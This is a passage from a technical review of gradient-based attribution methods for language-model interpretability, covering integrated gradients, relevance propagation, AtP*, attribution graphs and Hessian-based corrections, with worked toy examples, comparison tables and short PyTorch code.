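| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

EAP-IG with five steps should take roughly as much compute as 16 forward passes, compared with four for ordinary attribution patching, and the timings fit this estimate. EAP-GP takes almost five times as long as EAP-IG, partly because it needs a separate forward and backward pass to find each point.

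The gain on the indirect-object task is large, but avoiding flat regions doesn't by itself make a score more correct. Where the gradient along a path is zero, the metric isn't changing, so that part of the path should add nothing to an exact integral. Flat regions cause errors when the integral is approximated with only a few points and most of them fall there. EAP-GP also loses completeness because it multiplies by the straight-line difference instead of the movement along its own path. Adding more steps sometimes made its circuits worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to unstable gradient directions near the corrupted input. The case for EAP-GP therefore rests on its results on six short tasks in GPT-2 models.

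### Attribution patching in converged models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports a more serious failure of single gradients. McCann trained five copies of a small two-layer transformer to check whether brackets match, then replaced the output of each component with its average over the dataset and measured the change in loss. Attribution patching's estimates correlated negatively with the measured changes in three of the five models. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. In Pythia-70M, with whole blocks as the components, the correlation was 0.05. Integrated gradients with 32 steps, moving one component at a time, gave correlations above 0.9995 in the small models and 0.98 in Pythia.

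McCann's explanation is that gradients near a minimum of the loss are small and noisy, and the paper recommends integrated gradients as the default for converged models. But GPT-2 small is also fully trained, and Nanda's estimates for its attention heads were accurate. The difference probably lies in the metric. Suppose a component's output is $u = Wh$, where $W$ is a learned matrix. Scaling $W$ up by 1% scales $u$ up by 1% on every input. At a minimum of the training loss, this change has no first-order effect on the average loss, so the average of $g \cdot u$ over the training data must be zero. Attribution patching estimates the effect of setting $u$ to zero as $-g \cdot u$. When the metric is the training loss, the average estimate is therefore close to zero for *every* such component, however important it is, and an estimate from a small batch is mostly noise. If the component also has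 a learned bias, the same argument applies to shifting $u$ by a constant, and so to replacing $u$ with its mean. Training does not minimise the logit difference between two names, so the estimates for that metric don't cancel in this way.

The near-perfect correlations for integrated gradients are expected. Each component moves alone, so completeness guarantees that its score equals the measured effect, apart from the error of approximating the integral with 32 steps. McCann says this and treats the agreement as a check on the arithmetic.

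### How stable the circuits are

A ranking can do well on average and still depend heavily on the examples used to compute it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much the effect of corrupting an edge varies between examples. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the true effect was often about half its mean, while the standard deviation of attribution patching's estimates often exceeded their mean. The gradient therefore adds considerable noise to an effect that already varies.

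They then resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and reran EAP-IG on each version. Over three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two of the resulting circuits was 0.56, where overlap is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It rose to about 0.8 when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. Surprisingly, fresh data gave more stable circuits than resampled data, possibly because a resampled dataset repeats some examples and contains only about 63% of the original ones.

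Changing the method had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared seven settings with a reference circuit, the median of the seven. On the later-year task, the version of EAP-IG that moves activations had an overlap of only 0.10 with the reference, although both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs. Quite different sets of edges can evidently match the full model about equally well. The indirect-object results are harder to interpret. One overlap was 0.07, but the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, so one more or one fewer shared edge changes the overlap a lot. These circuits also didn't work well enough for the comparison to be very informative, since they disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs.

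Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap over at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much more consistency by looking at components instead of edges. They used EAP-IG to pick the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks for each of 1,000 examples, on six tasks and five models. Typically, 89% of the components in an example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other circuits for that task, compared with 4% for individual neurons.

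However, the consistent components were not specific to a task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Both results are partly explained by the fact that over 90% of the components in the Gemma 2 models' circuits were MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is 23 components, and only 26 of the 234 are MLP blocks. A method that selects nearly all of these blocks every time will produce similar circuits for any task.

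The circuits depended more on the attribution method than on the task. Li and Subramani also ran relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a modified backward signal. The component circuits that relevance patching and EAP-IG found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### The impossibility theorem

The scores of a complete method add up to a real change in the metric, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that using a feature's score to infer the effect of changing that feature can be no better than guessing.

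Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear has a narrower meaning here than in the axioms above. It means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, both qualify. The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores for one input and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near that input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". It assumes that the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood and that the class of models is flexible enough to include many piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks are. Under these conditions, for any rule that decides from the scores alone, the worst-case chance of being right under one description and the worst-case chance under the other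 add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

For example, one model might compute $x/2$ from a single feature $x$, and another might compute $x$ up to 1.5 and $3 - x$ after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, both outputs go from 0 to 1, so by completeness the feature's score is 1 in both models. But increasing $x$ slightly from 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The same problem arises with many features because, by linearity, adding separate functions of the other features doesn't change this feature's score.

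The toy network has the same problem with a different baseline. At $x = -4$ the neuron is off, $r_1 = -4$, and $M$ is 16, as it is on the clean run. With that baseline, $r_1$ scores zero, although the gradient at $r_1$ on the clean run is 8. A baseline of $x = -5$ gives $r_1$ a score of −9, even though raising $r_1$ on the clean run would raise the metric.

Without further assumptions about the model, the theorem therefore rules out two common inferences: that a positive score means increasing the activation will increase the metric, and that a score of zero means the metric is insensitive to the activation. This matters for steering, where someone picks SAE features by integrated gradients and then increases them beyond their current values. Moving one activation alone still shows what would happen if that activation took its baseline value, because that question is about the baseline itself.

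The guarantee is also about the worst case, so a method could fail on some contrived pair of models and still work well on trained networks. To address this objection, Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard datasets, where complete and linear methods also performed poorly at such inferences. They recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. For very small changes, the plain gradient is reliable because it measures their effect.

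Later papers draw different conclusions from the theorem. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) argue that it does not apply to their method, which learns a ranking of components by directly optimising performance on a task. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. This is not quite right, because integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, but satisfying them doesn't make the scores informative about nearby behaviour.

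*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Completeness here is a property of the ranking, not of a sum. The conflict arises because many models can fit the same data equally well while relying on different features. The result therefore limits conclusions about what models trained on a dataset have in common, but does not prevent a score from being correct for one fixed model on one input.

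## Changing the rules of the backward pass

Integrated gradients compensates for the weaknesses of a single gradient by averaging several. Other methods use one or a few backward passes but change the derivatives of some operations. The forward pass still computes the same activations, logits and metric, but the backward pass no longer returns the metric's gradient.

The modified gradients are the gradients of a different function, one that matches the model on this run but differs from it elsewhere. The simplest way to make such a function is a stop-gradient, written $[z]$, which keeps the value $z$ but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. In the toy network, $r_1 \cdot [r_1]$ equals 16 on the clean run, just as $r_1^2$ does. But $[r_1]$ is fixed at 4, so the code differentiates $4r_1$, and the gradient at $r_1$ is 4 instead of 8. At $r_1 = 5$, the original metric would be 25 and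 the new function 20. Rules that replace a derivative outright can be interpreted the same way, because any choice of slopes defines a set of linear operations that pass through the values of the run.

The plain gradient is already exact for a very small nudge, so no other rule can improve on it there. A different rule may still give a better estimate of the effect of a patch, which is a large change, or a better division of the metric's value among the activations. But it can also make the scores worthless. Guided Backprop changes the backward pass, and its scores barely changed in the randomisation tests when the model's weights were replaced with random ones.

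### Holding the norm constant

In this example, the metric is the first coordinate of $v / \lVert v \rVert$, where $v = (3, 4)$ has length 5. The division is RMSNorm without its constant factors.

```python
import torch
v = torch.tensor([3.0, 4.0], requires_grad=True)
plain  = (v / v.norm())[0]              # 0.6
frozen = (v / v.norm().detach())[0]     # 0.6
torch.autograd.grad(plain, v)           # (0.128, -0.096)
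torch.autograd.grad(frozen, v)          # (0.2, 0)
```

With the plain gradient, gradient times activation gives $3 \times 0.128 = 0.384$ and $4 \times (-0.096) = -0.384$, which sum to 0. The sum is 0 for any $v$, because rescaling $v$ doesn't change the normalised vector, so the gradient has no component along $v$. If the backward pass treats the length of $v$ as a constant, the scores are 0.6 and 0, which sum to the metric's value.

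Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the corresponding result for LayerNorm. If gradient times activation sums to $R$ at the layer's output, it sums to

$$R\left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right)$$

at the input, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of one millionth, only about a millionth of the total survives. In GPT-2 small, the final normalisation comes between the last block and the logits, so gradient times activation for the whole residual-stream vector after that block is close to zero on practically any input. That score obviously doesn't mean that the vector is unimportant. Ali and colleagues hold the square root in LayerNorm's denominator constant and leave the subtraction of the mean alone, since it is linear already.

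Whether this also improves the estimate of a patch depends on the patch:

| New value of $v$ | True change in metric | Plain gradient | Length held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | −0.6 | −0.384 | −0.6 |
| (−3, 4) | −1.2 | −0.768 | −1.2 |
| (3, 0) | +0.4 | +0.384 | 0 |
| (1.5, 2) | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

The second row is probably the most relevant to attribution patching. Holding the length constant is exact for the normalisation step if the replacement vector has the same length as the original, however far apart the two are. Two prompts that differ in one name often give residual-stream vectors of similar length, so it makes sense that this rule helps there.

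In the third row, the rule removes a real effect. Deleting the second coordinate shortens the vector, and the normalisation then scales up what is left. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) treat this compensation as self-repair that makes a component look less important than it is, and they hold the norm constant to exclude it. The effect of patching a single component includes this compensation, so someone trying to predict that effect may want to keep it.

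### Splitting a product

Gradient times input has the opposite problem with products, which it counts twice. The gradient of $uv$ is $v$ with respect to $u$ and $u$ with respect to $v$, so multiplying each gradient by its input and adding the results gives $2uv$. Edin and colleagues give the example of an input $X = 3$ with a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5, which makes the query 12, the key 15, and their product 180. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient times input predicts a fall of 360.

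Both problems follow from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. If multiplying all the inputs by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$, then gradient times input, summed over the inputs, equals $k$ times the output. The value of $k$ is 0 for a normalisation, 1 for a matrix multiplication, and 2 for a product of two activations.

The half rule replaces the product with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,uv + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[uv]$$

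which has the same value but half the gradient, so the scores sum to $uv$. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive the same split from the Shapley value. Starting from $u = v = 0$, whichever factor switches on first changes nothing and the second adds the whole product, so averaging over the two orders gives each factor half.

Transformers multiply activations together in up to three places: queries by keys, attention weights by values, and, in the gated MLPs of many recent models, "gate" values by "up" values. Each neuron in a gated MLP is the product of a gate value, which has gone through a nonlinear function, and an up value, which has not. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 have gated MLPs, but GPT-2 doesn't.

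The half rule is right when both factors go to zero together. If a patch changes only $u$, the plain gradient is exact and the half rule gives half the true effect. The toy network, whose metric is $r_1$ times itself, shows a case in between. Under the half rule, the gradients are 4 at $r_1$ and 8 at the neuron. For patching the corrupted $r_1$ into the clean run, the half rule correctly estimates an effect of −16, while the plain gradient estimates −32. For the neuron, which supplies only half of $r_1$, the true change is −12. The half rule estimates −8, which understates the change by 4, and the plain gradient estimates −16, which overstates it by 4.

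Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by exactly 2 is too coarse, because one head's output is only a part of the stream and may affect a later query much more than the key. They keep the rule because it improved their results.

### Relevance propagation through a transformer

These repairs come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes LRP as a set of backward rules, one for each type of layer. The pass starts with the metric's value, called its relevance, and each layer distributes all the relevance it receives among its inputs, so the total stays the same.

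For a linear layer, the basic rule divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution. If $z = 2x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 4$, the contributions to $z = 10$ are 6 and 4. If $z$ has a relevance of 5, the inputs receive 3 and 2. In general,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Dividing each relevance by its activation turns this into an ordinary backward pass. In the example, the coefficient at $z$ is $5/10 = 0.5$, and multiplying it by the weights gives 1 at $x_1$ and 0.5 at $x_2$. Relevance under this rule is therefore gradient times activation, and a researcher can compute it by adding a few `detach()` calls to the model. A bias, the constant a layer adds, also receives a share of the relevance, so the scores of the activations alone may not add up to the total.

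For a nonlinear function of one number, LRP passes the relevance through unchanged, which amounts to using the ratio of output to input as the slope. GELU is $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, so holding $\Phi(x)$ constant in the backward pass makes the slope equal to this ratio. At $x = -1$ the output is −0.159, so the ratio is 0.159. The true slope there is −0.083, because GELU dips slightly below zero before rising. Setting that input to 0 raises the output by 0.159, exactly as the ratio predicts, while the true slope predicts a fall of 0.083. But if a patch moves the input from −1 to 1, the output rises by 1.0 and the ratio predicts a rise of only 0.32.

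Attention is harder, because a head's output depends on its input through both the values and the attention weights. Ali and colleagues proved that gradient times activation does not generally preserve the total there. When the attention scores and the input vectors both average to zero under the head's weights, the excess is

$$2\sum_j \text{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial y_j}$$

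where $y_j$ is the head's output at position $j$, and $\text{Cov}_j$ is the covariance between the scores and the vectors they select. A head whose scores vary with the content of those vectors can therefore end up with too much or too little relevance. Their solution is to hold the attention weights constant, so the head becomes a fixed weighted average. The total is preserved and the backward pass gets slightly cheaper, but the queries and keys receive no relevance at all.

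AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, keeps the queries and keys in the pass. It splits products evenly and, for a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, uses

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

This rule no longer preserves the total at the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues argue that it should not, since a softmax gives positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero, and that part of the output cannot be attributed to any input. Substituting $R_j^{\text{out}} = s_j \bar s_j$, where $\bar s_j$ is the backward signal at output $j$, shows that the rule is ordinary gradient times activation through a softmax. It keeps the information about where the head attends but does not address saturation.

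They tested the methods on input tokens, replacing them once in order from highest score to lowest and once from lowest to highest. The first two columns below show the area between the two resulting confidence curves for Llama 2 7B. The last column shows how often the top-scoring token was part of the marked answer to a question given to Mixtral 8x7B.

| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia | Answer found |
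|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| Attention weights and norm held constant | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

A method that combines attention patterns with their gradients scored 9.79 on Wikipedia, close to AttnLRP's score, so some of AttnLRP's advantage over plain gradients does not require relevance rules.

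The same pass gives scores for internal activations. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which Phi-1.5 completes with "Arctic", one high-scoring neuron in layer 17 responds to text about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched that neuron off and strongly amplified another one associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store. Changing the two neurons together can therefore redirect the output, but the strong amplification would probably have had an effect even if the first neuron mattered little.

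Adding `detach()` calls requires editing each model's code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) avoids this with a program that walks through the graph PyTorch has already recorded. The program waits until all the relevance from an operation's outputs has arrived, then applies the rule for that type of operation.

### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, brought these rules into attribution patching. Relevance patching multiplies the difference between the two runs by the LRP coefficient instead of the gradient:

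$$\Delta M \approx \rho_{\text{clean}} \cdot (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

The method takes the same number of passes as attribution patching. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, it changes the backward pass only by treating the normalisation denominators and GELU's $\Phi(x)$ as constants. Qwen2 and Gemma 2 also need the half rule for their gated MLPs. The attention layers keep their ordinary derivatives.

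The test of RelP used 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences in which the two names swap roles, with the logit difference as the metric. It compared each method's estimates with the effects of real patches. The table gives the correlations, with the plain gradient first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
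| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

Only two stop-gradients greatly improve the estimates for some MLPs, but the improvement may be less broad than it looks. Nanda found the plain estimates accurate for nearly every MLP in GPT-2 small except the first, and a few large errors in one layer are enough to make a correlation very low. So the rise from 0.20 to 0.99 may mostly come from fixing that layer. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so estimates that were all double the true values would still score 1. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP's estimates are mediocre, and for attention outputs in GPT-2 small the plain gradient was slightly better.

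Jafari and colleagues also repeated the subject-verb agreement experiments of Marks and colleagues on SAE features in Pythia-70M. RelP's circuits accounted for about as much of the model's performance as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. All these tests used matched pairs of prompts and single-word predictions, so they don't show how well the rules work on longer text.

Li and Subramani found little overlap between RelP's circuits and EAP-IG's, and an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two methods' scores. RelP's component circuits varied more from one example to the next than EAP-IG's but were more specific to their task. Removing a task's own RelP circuit lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's, a much larger gap than with EAP-IG.

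### When attention scores compensate for each other

None of the rules so far handle a softmax that passes back almost no gradient. This can happen when the softmax saturates on a single token. Edin and colleagues show that it can also happen when a head spreads its attention over several tokens that carry the same information.

Suppose a head has attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 for three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the output is 0.991. Setting the first score to 0 moves nearly all of its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output falls by only 0.009. Setting both scores to 0 lowers it by 0.324. The gradient at score $j$ shows why a single change has so little effect:

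$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Here $s$ are the attention weights and $g$ are the gradients at those weights. Tokens with equal $g$ cancel, and tokens with a different $g$ have almost no weight. In the example, the gradient at each of the first two scores is 0.0045. Multiplying each gradient by its score and adding the products gives an estimated joint fall of 0.036, about a ninth of the actual fall.

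Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), recomputes the softmax in the backward pass at a temperature of 2, which halves all the scores first. The weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, so the third token counts for more. The formula then gives a joint fall of 0.24, or 0.12 if the derivative includes the factor of one half from halving the scores. Both figures are closer to 0.324, but are now far too large for changing one score alone.

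GIM combines this rule with a constant norm and the halving of all three kinds of product. Edin and colleagues found that attention scores compensated for each other, by their criteria, in every input they examined, an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. They also found that the warmer softmax better approximated the effect of changing the two largest scores together.

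The temperature rule nevertheless seems to matter least of the three. Edin and colleagues removed one rule at a time and measured how much the model's prediction weakened after the highest-scoring tokens were deleted. For Gemma 2 2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, full GIM scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 without the temperature rule, 0.37 without the constant norm and 0.09 without the halving. For Llama 3.2 1B, leaving out the temperature rule made almost no difference, at 0.68 against 0.69. On a fact-checking dataset, the score for Qwen 2.5 1.5B was higher without it, at 0.62 against 0.51.

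The theory behind the rule is also tentative. Edin and colleagues found the rule by trial and error, and chose the temperature using one model on two of the datasets in their evaluation. The rule assumes that a change upstream affects all the interacting scores at once, an assumption they call naive. They point out that whether to estimate a joint or an individual effect depends on the causal question. GIM scores higher than the other gradient methods on one measure of a benchmark for finding circuits, but Arora and colleagues have since reported better results with a learned ranking.

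### Dividing the signal among paths

Halving treats the two factors of a product as equally responsible. Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), the method of Jantsch and colleagues, makes the shares adjustable. It follows the same route as an ordinary backward pass from the target word's logit. Inside an attention head it divides the signal among the query, key and value paths, and inside a gated MLP between the gate and up paths:

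$$\mu_Q + \mu_K + \mu_V = 1, \qquad \mu_{\text{gate}} + \mu_{\text{up}} = 1$$

Several earlier rules are special cases. Setting $\mu_V = 1$ treats the attention weights as constant, as Ali and colleagues do. AttnLRP's two successive halvings correspond to $\mu_V = \tfrac12$ and $\mu_Q = \mu_K = \tfrac14$, and equal shares in the MLP give the half rule. LTP also holds the norm constant, uses the ratio of output to input for the gate's nonlinear function, and takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP. Without this softmax rule, LTP's scores would add up to the target's logit, but Jantsch and colleagues gave up this property for a more stable signal.

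LTP needs one forward pass, one backward pass and no corrupted prompt. To test its scores for input tokens, Jantsch and colleagues zeroed the top-scoring tokens, then zeroed all the others instead, and measured the probability of the right word each time. If the scores are good, the probability should be low without the top-scoring tokens and high without the others. On factual prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 28.1 for LTP, 14.6 for integrated gradients and 19.6 for the last layer's attention weights, the best alternative. LTP had a larger lead on film reviews, at 30.2 against 11.9. But when the task was to answer questions from a passage, averaging the model's attention weights gave 72.4, close to LTP's 74.8. That task probably depends mostly on finding the right place in the text, which attention weights already indicate.

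### The two repairs in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP*, a version of attribution patching, to reduce false negatives, which are important activations that get scores near zero. They traced the false negatives to two causes.

The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first scores 8 higher than the second. The first token's weight is 0.9997, and its slope with respect to the score is 0.0003. If a corrupted query changes the difference from 8 to −2, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.003, but it actually falls by 0.88.

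AtP* repairs this by running the softmax for real instead of choosing another slope for it. For a query, it combines the corrupted query with the clean keys, computes the new attention weights, and multiplies the change in the weights by the metric's gradient at those weights:

$$\Delta M \approx (s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial s}$$

If the gradient at the first token's weight is 3 and at the second's is 0, the estimate is −2.64, compared with −0.01 from the plain gradient. A patch to a key affects every later token that attends to it, so its estimate is a sum over those queries. Computing this naively for all the keys would take time cubic in the prompt's length, but Kramár and colleagues found a quadratic method. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. Unlike GIM's temperature, the correction estimates the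 effect of patching a single query or key, and it approximates only what happens after the softmax.

The second cause is cancellation. An activation can raise the metric directly, through the residual stream, and lower it indirectly, through a later layer. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. A 10% error in the indirect effect, making it −0.99, shrinks the estimate to 0.01.

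The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers. Each time it blocks the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream, which is a stop-gradient on that layer's output. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\Delta M_{\ell}\big|$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because one of the passes blocks the layer that contains the activation, which removes the activation's direct effect. If $L = 12$ in the example and the whole indirect effect goes through one later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the activation's own layer gives 0, and each of the other ten passes gives 0.01. The sum is 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives a score of 0.10. The close agreement with the true total is a coincidence, but the score would be well above zero in any similar case. It would also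 be above zero if the two effects cancelled exactly and the activation had no effect on the metric, but a real patch would then rule the activation out.

To test the cancellation explanation, Kramár and colleagues looked at three of the worst false negatives that GradDrop had corrected among MLP neurons. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so the cancellation must have been between two indirect effects.

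For the one task plotted in detail, recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement on Pythia-12B's attention activations. In the overall comparison of compute, GradDrop's extra backward passes made AtP* look worse than this correction alone, even though GradDrop found activations the correction missed.

### Attribution graphs

With enough stop-gradients, everything that remains between two points in the model is linear. The gradient is then the same for large and small changes, and gradient times activation becomes an exact account of the linear model. Attribution graphs use this idea. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built them for an 18-layer language model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in four steps:

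1. Train cross-layer transcoders to replace the MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output instead of rebuilding its own input. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the original model on a prompt, and add the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoders' prediction as a constant error term.
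3. Hold the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values from that run.
4. Compute the direct effect of every active feature, token embedding and error term on every later feature and on the output logits.

For a source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ and a target feature $t$, the edge in the graph is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s}$$

where $h_t$ is the target's input before its threshold. The derivative has stop-gradients on all MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators, so it covers only the paths that go straight from one feature to the other. Effects that pass through a third feature appear as two edges. The backward pass for one target gives the edges from all of its sources.

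The edges into a feature add up to its input exactly, without the double counting of ordinary gradient scores. In the toy network with $r_1$ as the metric, a stop-gradient on the neuron leaves two edges into $r_1$, one from $r_0$ and one from the neuron. Each edge is 2, and they sum to $r_1$'s value of 4. The edge from $r_0$ to the neuron's input is also 2, and adding the constant −1 gives the correct input of 1.

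This exactness applies to the replacement model, and the original model may compute the same output differently. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model reproduced its top prediction on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that the model predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence. With the error terms, the outputs match because these constants add back whatever the features missed. An error term has no incoming edges, so a graph that depends heavily on one leaves part of the computation unexplained. The linear description also stops being accurate for the original model after any change large enough to switch features on or off or to alter the attention patterns.

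For this reason Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in the original model and compared the results with the graphs. The two broadly agreed, with some deviations. The full graphs can have millions of edges, so they usually removed about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduced the behaviour explained by about 20%. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method for open-weight models. Its library, *circuit-tracer*, can run the same kind of feature intervention.

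The most important omission in the March 2025 method is how attention patterns form. The method treats the patterns as constants, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the head attended there. Wang and colleagues found that the second "John" in the store sentence influences GPT-2 small largely by changing where later heads attend, so that they copy "Mary". A graph with constant attention would show the heads copying "Mary" but not how the repeated "John" led them to copy that name.

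In a similar case, Ameisen and colleagues asked the 18-layer model to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the "N" already given. In the graph, the answer, "DAG", traced back to the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and "National" had almost no effect on the logit. They suspect that "National" mattered mainly by directing attention to the other words, an effect their method could not detect.

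## Checking gradient scores against interventions

Attribution patching predicts the result of a patch, so researchers can check it by running the patch and comparing the two results. Running every patch would make the prediction pointless, so they test a sample or use second derivatives to find where the prediction is likely to fail.

How accurate gradient scores appear depends on how they are compared with interventions. Most activations in a large model have almost no effect on the metric, so the average error over all activations is a poor measure of the error on the few that matter. Even scores that exactly match the effect of changing each activation alone can select a poor circuit, because testing a circuit changes many activations at once.

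### The error of a single gradient

Suppose a patch changes an activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$. A Taylor expansion along the straight line between the two values gives

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi$$

The first term is attribution patching's estimate. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric at $a$ when all downstream activations are allowed to change. The second term therefore reflects how fast the gradient changes along the swap. $\Phi$ is the remainder. Doubling $\delta$ doubles the first term, quadruples the second and, for small changes, multiplies the remainder by about eight.

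For the toy neuron on the clean run, $M = (2+2a)^2$ and the second derivative is 8. Patching in the corrupted value changes the neuron from 1 to 0, so $\delta = -1$ and the second-order term is $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 8 \cdot (-1)^2 = 4$. Adding this to the first-order estimate of −16 gives −12, which is exactly the true change because the metric is quadratic in the neuron.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use this expansion to correct scores and to flag doubtful ones. Their reliability score compares the second term with the first:

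$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|g\cdot\delta|}$$

A value near 0 suggests the estimate is accurate, while at 1 the curvature is large enough to cancel or double the estimate. The neuron's value is 4/16 = 0.25.

| Patch in the toy network | Estimate | Second term | Corrected | True change | $\tilde R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, corrupted into clean | −16 | +4 | −12 | −12 | 0.25 |
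| $r_1$, corrupted into clean | −32 | +16 | −16 | −16 | 0.5 |
| $r_0$, corrupted into clean | −48 | +36 | −12 | −16 | 0.75 |
| $a$, clean into corrupted | 0 | +4 | +4 | +4 | infinite |
| $r_0$, clean into corrupted | 0 | +4 | +4 | +16 | infinite |

The correction is inexact at $r_0$ because the ReLU switches on or off partway through the swap. When the estimate is zero, Zhang and Wang set the score to infinity, which flags the activation.

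Kinks can also make the reliability score miss an error entirely. If the metric is $r_1$ instead of its square, the network is piecewise linear, so every second derivative is zero. The reliability score for patching the corrupted $r_0$ into the clean run is then 0, even though the estimate is wrong, as shown earlier. The same could happen with sparse autoencoders that use a ReLU or keep only the largest features, which Zhang and Wang leave to future work.

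A correction that takes less compute uses only the curvature of the neuron's own nonlinear function, which has a simple formula. In the toy network this would correct nothing, because the ReLU has no curvature at the clean value and the whole error comes from the later squaring step. Zhang and Wang found a correlation of only 0.04 between a neuron's local curvature and the curvature of the metric. Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

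### A second backward pass

The Hessian for one residual-stream vector in GPT-2 small has about 590,000 entries, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. This Hessian-vector product is the gradient of the number $g\cdot\delta$, so a second backward pass computes it:

```python
import torch
a = torch.tensor(1.0, requires_grad=True)    # the neuron, with r0 held at 2
delta = torch.tensor(-1.0)
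M = (2 + 2 * a) ** 2

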